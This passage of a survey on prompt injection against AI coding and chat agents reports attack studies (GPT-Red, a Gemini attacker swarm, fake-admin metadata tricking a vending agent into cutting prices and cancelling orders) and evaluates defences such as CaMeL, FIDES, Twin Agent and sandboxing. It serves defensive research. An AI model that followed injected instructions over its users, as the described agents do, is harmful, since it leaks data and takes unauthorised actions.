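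OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. It kept all coding-agent tasks out of that part of the training to see whether resistance would carry over to them. GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks in each group of held-out tests, which included coding. These rates are much lower than they would be over all attempts, because OpenAI had selected attacks that were already known to work.

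Results on other tests were better. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6 in scenarios from the Gray Swan competition, fewer than 4% of its attempts succeeded. GPT-5.6 resisted 95.9% of direct injections that imitate the model's private reasoning, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1. It also resisted all of the competition's human-written attacks, after the researchers corrected one grading error. However, GPT-Red supplied the training attacks and most of the test attacks, so an attacker using different methods might find weaknesses that GPT-Red never explored.

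The training rules also leave out some of the attacks that matter most to Priya. GPT-Red is not allowed to edit privileged files such as AGENTS.md, so GPT-5.6's results are weak evidence of how well it resists poisoned rules files. Wallace and colleagues add that GPT-Red has had less training on attacks that develop over several turns, like the hour of pressure that wore down Ash.

In one test, GPT-Red attacked Vendy, an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, takes requests from customers in Slack, sets prices and orders stock. GPT-Red received a description of Vendy and a simulation to practise on. It then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for $0.50, and cancel another customer's order. The attack used fake metadata that identified the message as coming from a trusted administrator. If Lena typed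 similar metadata in a team's channel, a relay program that checked the account behind each message would catch it without any change to the model.

### Google DeepMind's attacker swarm

By autumn 2026, attacks transferred from the Gray Swan competition succeeded less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, November 2026) cites that figure from Google's safety report on Gemini 4 Argon and concludes that it does not mean developers have solved prompt injection.

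One test uses 100 scenarios in which the injected goal is harmless but unrelated to the user's task. In one scenario, the user asks an agent to book a tutoring session, and the injected instruction is to record blood pressure and heart rate readings. Because the goal is harmless, the test measures whether the model uses an instruction's source to decide whether to follow it.

The attacker is a group of 16 agents in eight teams. Each agent writes injections, tries them on the target and sees the score. Agents can read a leaderboard of the best attempts and leave notes for one another, and each team starts with a strategy from a database of methods that worked before. The agents share 320 tries per scenario. The scoring requires the target to call the right tool with almost exactly the right details.

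With Gemini 4 Argon as the attacker, these are the shares of scenarios in which each target resisted every attempt:

| Target | First 150 tries | All 320 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 3% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 31% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 87% | 66% |
| Kimi K3 | 5% | 1% |
| GLM-5.3 | 1% | 1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1% | 1% |

Google switched off its safeguards outside the model for this test, so the figures describe the Gemini models, not the products built on them. Argon's 66% may still overstate its resistance, because the database of strategies stayed fixed during the main runs. In a separate test on Gemini 3.8 Flash, the researchers let an initially empty database grow as attacks succeeded, and resistance at 150 tries was 5%, compared with 34% with a fixed database. They don't report the same test on Argon.

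### Why both Google results can be true

Argon fails in a third of these scenarios even though its family resists more than 99% of transferred attacks, because the two tests use different kinds of attack. People wrote the transferred attacks in 2025 for older models, and the attacks don't change when they fail. Gray Swan also shared attack data with participating developers to help them make models more robust. The swarm wrote new injections for Argon and revised them based on its responses.

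The goals differ too. Most of the competition's goals were plainly bad for the user, so a model could refuse them by recognising the harm. Also, one rate is a share of individual attacks, while the other is the share of scenarios in which none of up to 320 attempts worked.

Kurakin and colleagues didn't vary these factors one at a time, so each factor's contribution is unknown. Harmless goals can't fully explain the result, because the three Flash models never broke Argon when they attacked it with the same goals and 150 tries. A smaller comparison suggests that the set-up matters a great deal. The swarm broke about 89% of the harmless-goal scenarios within 150 tries when GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash. A version of the same attack broke 6 out of 80 AgentDojo scenarios when it had only 25 tries and Google's external safeguards were on.

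The transferred attacks better represent the risk to Priya from a stranger who copies a known injection into an issue, while the swarm better represents the risk from someone who has prepared an attack specifically for her assistant.

### What repeated attempts do to a small rate

Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and that the attempts are independent, so that one result tells you nothing about the next. The chance that n attempts all fail is 0.99ⁿ, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

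1 − 0.99ⁿ

The attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is 9.6% after 10 attempts, 50% after 69, 63.4% after 100 and 96.0% after 320. A public project may receive more than 69 issues in a month, and anyone can open one.

Real attempts aren't independent. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark, which allows a direct comparison:

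| Attempts | Reported success | Prediction if attempts were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 33.6% | 38.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 99.2% |

The formula predicts far too high a success rate at 100 attempts, probably because some scenarios are much harder than others. Suppose an attack has a 2% chance per attempt in half of all scenarios and no chance in the rest. The average is still 1%, but after 100 attempts the attacker has succeeded in only 43% of scenarios, and further attempts can never raise that above 50%. For the same reason, trying small variations on an attack that is unlikely to work adds little to the chance of success.

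An attacker who sees why one attempt failed can improve the next, which can raise the success rate over time. In the DeepMind study, the swarm's attacks on Argon succeeded in 13 of 100 scenarios during the first 150 tries and in 21 more during the remaining 170. If the chance of success per try had stayed the same, about 13 more would have been expected. The remaining scenarios should also have been harder, so the swarm was probably improving, although 100 scenarios are too few to be sure.

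Outside a test, the target can also change. Priya might notice a strange issue and block its author, which would end the attempts, or she might notice nothing because the first few failed without any visible sign. A test that allowed a hundred attempts is therefore a better basis for estimating the risk from a hundred than a published success rate for one.

### Training against improving attackers

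OpenAI hopes that stronger attackers will produce stronger defenders, which will then train stronger attackers. But Kurakin and colleagues emphasise the risk that more capable models will also write better injections. Their results for different pairs of Gemini models are relevant to both views. The table gives the share of scenarios in which the target resisted the first 150 tries.

| Target | Attacked by Gemini 3.6 Flash | Attacked by a copy of itself | Attacked by Gemini 4 Argon |
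|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 17% | 17% | 3% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 79% | 82% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 76% | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 87% |

The newest model does far better than the oldest against any fixed attacker, and the problem looks solved when the attacker is Gemini 3.6 Flash. The middle column is a fairer test of whether defence is outpacing attack, because both sides improve together. Resistance there jumped from 17% to 82% in one step, then fell to 73% and rose to 87%. The overall progress is real, but most of it came in that one step, and the later changes don't show a clear trend.

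General ability doesn't seem to make a model resistant to prompt injection by itself. Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash do well on ordinary benchmarks but resisted almost no attacks. In the Gray Swan competition, scores on a hard science test correlated only weakly with resistance, and the correlation was not statistically significant. Dziemian and colleagues conclude that the model's family and training matter more. This is good evidence that training works, and it means that teams running an open model on their own machines can't safely assume that a capable model is also robust.

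Developers' one current advantage is that they can train against attacker models that outsiders can't use. GPT-Red is internal, and Google ran Argon as an attacker without its usual safety classifiers. Attackers using the open models would have done much worse against Argon, which resisted each of the three in at least 96% of scenarios at 150 tries. So the claim that attackers improve as fast as defenders is too pessimistic for a newly released model whose developer trains it hard against these attacks.

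A deployed model can become easier to redirect when attackers get stronger, even if the model doesn't change. Gemini 3.7 Flash resisted 79% of scenarios when Gemini 3.6 Flash attacked it, but 31% when Argon did. If attackers as strong as Argon become widely available, this could happen to Priya's assistant, which is one reason Dziemian's and Kurakin's teams also want limits outside the model.

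## Engineering evidence: limiting what a misled assistant can do

Even the most resistant models sometimes follow an injection, so engineers can assume that one will eventually succeed and restrict what the assistant could then do. A few of these restrictions are supported by mathematical proofs that hold under stated assumptions, and others by benchmark results. The published advice on sandboxes and chat channels is based mostly on engineers' experience.

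### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) describes three abilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: reading private data, taking in text that an attacker could have written, and sending information to the outside. Priya's assistant has all three, because it can read the build server's configuration, read the stranger's issue, and post a public comment. Removing any one of them would prevent this theft.

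According to Willison, vendors have usually fixed such flaws by blocking the route by which data could be sent out, but they can do this only within their own products. Someone who connects several tools through MCP may create the dangerous combination without noticing. GitHub's MCP server had all three abilities by itself, since it could read public issues, read private repositories and create pull requests. Willison also dismisses filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, calling that rate "very much a failing grade" in web security.

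His warning is about theft. Lena's request to release untested code involves no private data, and neither does an instruction to delete a repository. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers these cases as well. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrustworthy inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate externally.

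A session here means a stretch of work that begins with an empty context. If a task needs all three properties in one session, the agent must have human supervision or another reliable check.

One of Meta's examples is an internal coding agent that can access and change production systems. To satisfy the rule, its developers filter everything it reads by author. The same filter would keep the stranger's issue from Priya's assistant, even though Tom linked to it because it might explain the failure. Priya could let the assistant read the issue and then approve its changes herself, but she would face the problems of human approval.

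The rule is easy to misapply. Cline's bug-sorting machine had access to a sensitive system through the cache it shared with the publishing job, but a maintainer might reasonably have concluded otherwise because the machine could not change Cline's code. Meta reports no tests of the rule and says the rule doesn't prevent lesser harms, such as misinformation in the agent's reply.

### One task in CaMeL

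CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) lets an assistant use untrusted text without showing it to the model that decides what to do. It builds on Willison's Dual LLM pattern (2023), in which the model that has tools doesn't read untrusted text and a second model, which has no tools, reads it instead. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) and *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) both describe how CaMeL works.

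Suppose Priya asks the assistant to read the linked bug report and message the reporter about anything unclear. A model called the planner sees her request and the descriptions of the tools, but not the report. It writes a program, which might look like this:

```
report = get_issue(link)
question = ask_reader("Write a question about anything unclear", report.text)
send_message(to=report.author, text=question)
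```

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the report and stores it under a name, with a record of its source. The planner can refer to the report by that name but can't see its contents. The interpreter then gives the report to the second model and stores the resulting question, marked as derived from a stranger's text. Before sending the message, it checks the sources of the recipient and the question against a policy. The recipient is the account name in GitHub's own records, so a sensible policy would allow the message.

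The second model may well follow the instructions in the stranger's paragraph about the build server. But it has no tools and has not been given the configuration. The planner's program also has no step that reads the configuration or posts a comment, so at worst the stranger receives an odd question.

An attacker can also do harm with a value that contains no instruction. *SPA* (2026) gives the example of a bank transfer that follows the user's plan exactly but goes to an account number the attacker supplied. If Priya had asked the assistant to write to the contact address in the report, the stranger could have put any address there. Because the interpreter tracks where each value came from, it can stop that message or ask Priya about the address.

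In *Twin Agent*, Hu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) measured how much this protection reduces task completion on AgentDojo, using Gemini 2.5 Flash. No attacks succeeded against CaMeL, while 41.5% succeeded against the undefended agent. But CaMeL completed only 30.9% of the tasks, compared with 61.9% for the undefended agent. Hu and colleagues had cut the planner's retries from ten to three to save computation, and they give about 35% as the figure in CaMeL's original paper. Li and colleagues describe CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo as high, so one model's score does not establish how much the design reduces task completion in general.

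### What the guarantee leaves out

CaMeL's protection doesn't depend on a model recognising an attack, so rewording the attack doesn't help an attacker get around it. But Kolluri and colleagues explain that CaMeL and similar systems depend on the user, the planner and the tools being trustworthy. The guarantee doesn't cover direct injection, jailbreaks or malicious instructions in a tool's description. It also doesn't cover ordinary errors, such as a planner misunderstanding the request.

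The exclusion of direct injection matters in a chat channel because, if the relay program gives the planner the whole Slack thread as the user's request, the design treats Lena's message as trusted. The planner might then write a program that releases the code without tests, and the interpreter would run it without breaking any rule. The guarantee can cover Lena's message only if the relay program checks her account and marks the message as untrusted.

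An attacker can also corrupt the second model's output. The stranger might get it to report that the bug is harmless, and Priya might then make a bad decision herself. A team can forbid untrusted text in a particular message, but not when the task is to tell Priya what a stranger wrote.

### How FIDES tracks trust

FIDES, a Microsoft system, uses a similar separation but lets the planner look at hidden data when it needs to. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give every piece of data two labels. One marks it as trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and the other lists who may read it. If the agent derives z from x and y, the new label is

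ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y)

The operator ⊔ combines two labels into one that is at least as restrictive as either. Combining T with U gives U, so a summary that draws on both Priya's notes and the stranger's issue is untrusted. When labels list permitted readers, combining them keeps only the people on both lists. If Priya and Tom may read one file and Tom and Lena may read another, only Tom may read something derived from both.

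Each tool has a policy that sets the most restrictive labels it accepts. FIDES allows a call to tool f with arguments a₁, …, aₙ only if

ℓ ⊑ π(f) and ℓᵢ ⊑ πᵢ for every argument i

Here ℓ is the label of the context in which the planner chose the call, ℓᵢ is the label of an argument, the π terms are the policy's limits, and ⊑ means "no more restrictive than". A policy for sending messages might require a trusted decision and a trusted recipient but accept untrusted text in the message. For tools that send data out, Microsoft's policies also permit a call made in an untrusted context if every recipient is already allowed to read the data. A public comment containing the build server's configuration would fail that test.

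When the planner opens a hidden value, its whole context becomes untrusted, and FIDES blocks many actions from then on. To avoid this, the planner can ask a second model a narrow question about the value. When Priya says to restore the old library only if the report describes a leap-year error, the planner needs just a yes or no. An answer chosen from k options carries at most log₂ k bits, so a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. That is too little to contain a new instruction, so a policy may let the agent act on it.

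An attacker who controls only one bit can still cause trouble if he wants one of the permitted outcomes. The stranger could falsely report a leap-year error because he knows how to exploit a flaw in the old library. FIDES would limit him to the actions Priya had already offered, but it couldn't verify his report.

Costa and colleagues prove what this kind of label tracking can enforce. For secrecy, the proof covers information that passes directly through values, but not what an observer can infer from the agent's choices, such as when the agent sends a fixed message only if a secret has a certain value. The proof also assumes that someone has labeled every source of data correctly.

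### What FIDES achieved on AgentDojo

With GPT-4o, AgentDojo's injections had 152 real successes against an undefended agent and none against FIDES with its policies on. With the policies off, FIDES allowed 21, so separating the models did not stop every attack. AgentDojo's automatic scoring recorded three successes with the policies on, but the team rejected all three after review. Across all systems tested, the rejected cases included blocked actions, actions that the policies permitted, and attacks that changed only some text. The zero therefore means no attack broke the policies, but an attack could still have affected what the user read.

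The table shows the percentage of tasks completed when nobody was attacking.

| Agent with GPT-4o | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary planner, no policies | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary planner, with policies | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with policies | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

Costa and colleagues report that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic planner under the same policies. Compared with an agent that has no policies, average task completion across the four environments falls from 84% to 50%, and in the Slack environment it falls by almost half.

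Some of that loss came from GPT-4o's mistakes in handling hidden values. OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, raised completion in the travel environment from 41% to 68%. Other failures were by design, because many banking tasks told the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it. Even a better model can't complete those tasks without breaking the policy or asking somebody.

The tests also left out FIDES's method of restricting the second model to a fixed set of answers, because few AgentDojo tasks needed it. Coding work often needs something like it, since what the assistant should do next depends on what it has just read.

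### Coding tasks where the data decides the next step

CaMeL's program can contain branches, but the planner has to write them all in advance, and a developer rarely knows the whole plan before reading the bug report. Such plans quickly get unwieldy when an agent operates a whole computer. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), they averaged 41 tool calls and 213 lines of code, compared with 5 calls and 52 lines for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo.

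Li and colleagues built AgentDyn to test tasks that can't be planned in advance. They count only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks as needing new plans along the way, though Costa and colleagues, using a broader definition, class more than 40% of the banking and Slack tasks as dependent on data. AgentDyn has 60 tasks in shopping, daily life and GitHub repository management, and each requires the agent to follow a helpful instruction from a third party. The results below are for GPT-4o, averaged over the three areas.

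| Defence | Tasks completed without attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

DRIFT starts with a plan but can approve some departures from it, and Progent changes which tools the agent may use as the work proceeds. CaMeL completed no tasks with any of the four models in the main comparison, so its perfect security score is uninformative.

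AgentDyn puts designs that limit the agent at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues told every agent to finish its task without asking the user for confirmation, although a blocked agent should ask. The benchmark also used a generic static attack, so defences that rely on a model's judgement look better than they would against a determined attacker. Li and colleagues consider Meta SecAlign the most practical of the defences. It completed 55% of tasks, and 9% of attacks on it succeeded, but it failed almost completely against the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues.

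Hu and colleagues tested a looser separation on real software bugs. In their system, an Explore Agent reads the bug report, and a Safe Agent runs commands and edits the code without ever seeing the report. At each step, the Explore Agent reviews the Safe Agent's work so far and may send it a hint of up to 100 characters. A detector screens the hints, and the Safe Agent's prompt includes a warning that they are untrusted.

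The team took 232 debugging tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark built from GitHub issues, and added to each issue an instruction to write or delete a certain file. All the agents ran on GPT-5.2.

| Agent | Bugs fixed | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 61.2% | 97.0% |
| Separated, with no hints | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent | 62.5% | 0.0% |
| Twin Agent, adaptive attack | 62.5% | 4.7% |

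Under strict separation, the system fixed no bugs because the agent that could edit the code had no information about what was wrong with it. With short hints, the system fixed about as many bugs as the undefended agent, at roughly twice the cost. This result is the best evidence so far that a coding agent can keep most of its usefulness under such limits.

For the adaptive attack, the team used an automated search to write malicious hints, then added instructions to the bug report for the Explore Agent to copy them. In a separate test of that step, the agent copied them every time. The detector let at least one malicious hint through in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the Safe Agent carried out the attack in 11. None of the attacks worked when the team reran those 11 tasks five times each, which suggests that luck played a large part, though an attacker who tried repeatedly could also get lucky.

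Twin Agent has no formal guarantee, and the test leaves two risks largely unexamined. First, the Safe Agent reads the repository freely, so the design offers no obvious protection against a poisoned rules file or test. Second, an attacker could disguise a harmful change as the bug fix, but the injected goals in the test were unrelated to the bug. A hint such as "set this option to false" fits easily into 100 characters, and the Safe Agent might accept it as the fix even if it switched off a security check.

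### Sandboxes, outgoing traffic and credentials

Most teams can restrict an agent's environment without redesigning the agent. A sandbox limits which files, programs and network addresses the software inside it can reach. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* sets out what its AI Red Team considers necessary. The team bases this advice on its experience attacking such systems and gives no measurements.

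NVIDIA wants the operating system to enforce the limits. The agent's own program can inspect a command before running it, but it can't inspect what that command then starts, so an approved test run may launch code that nobody has approved. The operating system can apply the same limits to every process in the sandbox, which makes this a suitable protection against the planted test code that Codex ran without reading.

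One of NVIDIA's mandatory measures is egress control, which limits the outside addresses the environment can contact. This makes stolen files harder to send out and keeps an attacker from controlling the machine remotely. NVIDIA also recommends restricting DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, because an attacker can hide data in the lookups. Claude Tag's sandbox also limits connections to a list of permitted addresses.

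An assistant can still leak data through a permitted address. Priya's assistant needs access to GitHub to read the issue, and the stranger wants it to post the configuration in a GitHub comment, so a rule that allows all traffic to GitHub would allow the theft. The team would also have to give the assistant a credential that can read issues but not comment on them, or keep the configuration out of its reach.

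The other mandatory controls restrict which files an agent can write. An agent should not write outside its workspace, because some files elsewhere run automatically when a developer opens a terminal. It should also be unable to change its own configuration, including rules files, even if the user approves. That ban would have blocked Rehberger's attack on Copilot's settings. If the operating system enforced it on every process, it would also have stopped the malicious library in NVIDIA's Codex test from writing an AGENTS.md file. It would not protect against a harmful rules file already in a repository when the developer downloaded it.

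For passwords and keys, NVIDIA recommends a defence called secret injection. A program outside the sandbox can hold the credential and add it to approved requests, so that the agent uses it without seeing it. A prompt injection then can't make the agent reveal the key, but it may still get the agent to misuse the access the key gives. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions are authorised. It advises security teams to check on whose behalf an agent is acting, which is the same problem that Priya's and Lena's messages pose.

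NVIDIA's guidance leaves the user to deal with manipulated output. Its controls would not stop an agent from writing a subtle flaw into code it is allowed to edit, and that code would leave the sandbox when a developer accepted the change.

### Limits on a chat channel

An agent in a chat channel needs limits on who can instruct it as well as on what it can do. OpenClaw's *Prompt injection*, part of the documentation for the program that runs the Discord agents, recommends accepting private messages only from approved senders. For group chats, it recommends that the agent respond only when mentioned and that operators restrict which parts of the conversation the agent can read.

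An allowlist of senders would prevent Lena from calling on the assistant. Her message might still reach the model when Priya calls on the assistant in the same thread, so the limit on reading matters too. An allowlist also doesn't restrict what each approved person may ask for. Tom and Priya would both be on it, although Tom may not have the right to overrule her. The list should identify people by account ID, not display name.

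Separate sessions stop text in one conversation from influencing another. OpenClaw can handle each incoming email in its own session, but its documentation warns that the agent in that session keeps the same tools and file access. A malicious email could therefore do as much damage as in a shared session, except that it couldn't add text to other conversations. Separation can also remove useful evidence, as when Ash accepted the false "Chris" only in a new private channel that lacked the earlier messages.

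OpenClaw therefore advises sending untrusted email to a dedicated agent with restricted tools, and passing only a summary to the main agent. This is weaker than CaMeL's separation, because the main agent reads the summary. The Twin Agent experiment shows the risk. In one test, its Explore Agent copied the attacker's text into every hint. OpenClaw also lets agents message each other by default, so an operator who wants this separation has to restrict those messages.

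The platform team could also separate permissions by channel, giving the public channel an agent that reads build logs and issues and keeping the tools for publishing releases in a private channel. Claude Tag's administrators can attach permissions to channels in this way. Lena could then ask about the release in public without being able to start one, as long as the public agent could not pass her request to the private one.

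OpenClaw's sandbox is optional, and unless an operator turns it on, the agent runs commands on the host computer. Its documentation advises users to treat choosing a model that resists prompt injection as the "first and cheapest layer" and to rely on firm limits to prevent any damage they couldn't accept.

In one test of OpenClaw, *LivePI* (2026) reports that a plug-in enforcing seven custom rules reduced attack success to 0%, with little loss on 123 ordinary tasks. The researchers wrote the rules for the risks in their own test environment and then reran their own attacks. The result shows that a few simple rules can stop attacks the operator has foreseen, but it is weaker evidence about unforeseen ones.

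### Human and automatic approval

When a limit blocks something useful, the agent can ask a person for approval. This works only if the person understands the request and is willing to refuse it. NVIDIA warns of habituation, where developers who see constant requests start approving them without reading. Kolluri and colleagues call this confirmation fatigue and cite earlier research on how people respond to security warnings. The concern is plausible, but neither publication measures how often developers approve a dangerous command from a coding agent, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

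Automatic approval reduces the interruptions, and Willison notes in *30 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"* that Claude Code's auto mode is the default on the Pro, Max and Team plans. To judge such a system, an operator needs to know how often it lets harmful actions through and how often it stops ordinary ones.

The errors of an automatic check and a person can add up. Suppose the check lets a share m of harmful actions through and passes the rest to a person, who approves a share a of them. The share of harmful actions that go ahead is

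m + (1 − m)a

If, to take invented numbers, a check misses 5% of harmful actions and a tired developer approves 40% of those it catches, 43% go ahead. Cutting the miss rate to 1% would reduce this only to about 41%, while a developer who refused every harmful action flagged by the original check would reduce it to 5%. A better check may therefore achieve little if people approve many of the harmful actions it flags. False alarms make this worse. If the check wrongly stops 1% of ordinary actions, an agent that takes 500 of them a day will interrupt its user unnecessarily five times a day.

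NVIDIA's approach reserves human approval for unusual actions. The agent can work freely inside its workspace, the organisation forbids a list of the most dangerous actions whatever the user says, and a person decides on the rest. NVIDIA also rejects letting the agent reuse a permission that the user granted once, because an attacker could exploit it later.

### Whether the limits cost too much

Coding agents are useful because they can read an unfamiliar bug report, work out what to do and do it. A design that completes half as many tasks loses much of that benefit, so a team may switch the protection off. The results on AgentDyn support this objection.

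Kolluri and colleagues reply that the usual comparison is unfair because it credits the undefended agent with every task it completes, as though nobody had to supervise it. Products such as GitHub Copilot stop for approval before many consequential actions. An agent that tracks trusted and untrusted data can proceed without asking whenever an action complies with the policy, so its limits may save people time.

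To test this, they counted how many approvals different agents would need on AgentDojo. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES whose planner knows the policies and tries to avoid breaking them. These are the results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed with no approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Ordinary planner with labels | 32.4 | 35.5% |
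| FIDES | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With o4-mini, Prudentia needed a total of 19.2 approvals across all the tasks it completed successfully, and FIDES needed 36.8 (both averaged over five runs), although Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% against 75.7%). This is good evidence that tracking trust can reduce interruptions. But no people took part, and the team assumed that a person would approve the right actions and refuse the wrong ones.

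Prudentia avoids some approval requests by asking the user to endorse a whole document. If an email contains ten tasks, one endorsement replaces ten requests. The endorsement also makes everything in the email trusted, so an injection hidden among the tasks would gain the user's authority. With fewer requests, the user may read each one more carefully, but a careless answer could do more harm.

Prudentia blocked every attack in tests on simulated GitLab and Reddit sites, needed no approvals, and completed at least as many tasks as the undefended agent. The tasks were to comment on a post or upvote it, so the agent never had to read the untrusted text to decide what to do. It would be much harder to diagnose Priya's build failure without reading text that might contain an attack.

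How much these limits hinder the work depends largely on which abilities the task needs. To restore the old version of the library, Priya's assistant needs a copy of the repository, the build log and perhaps the issue. It doesn't need the build server's configuration, permission to comment in public or a credential for publishing releases. It could work in a sandbox without any of these and give Priya a proposed change to review, so she makes one decision about the result instead of approving each command. She would have to read the changed lines, because the assistant's summary could be misleading. A team that wants its assistant to publish releases unattended has a harder choice, because the assistant needs the credential to do that.
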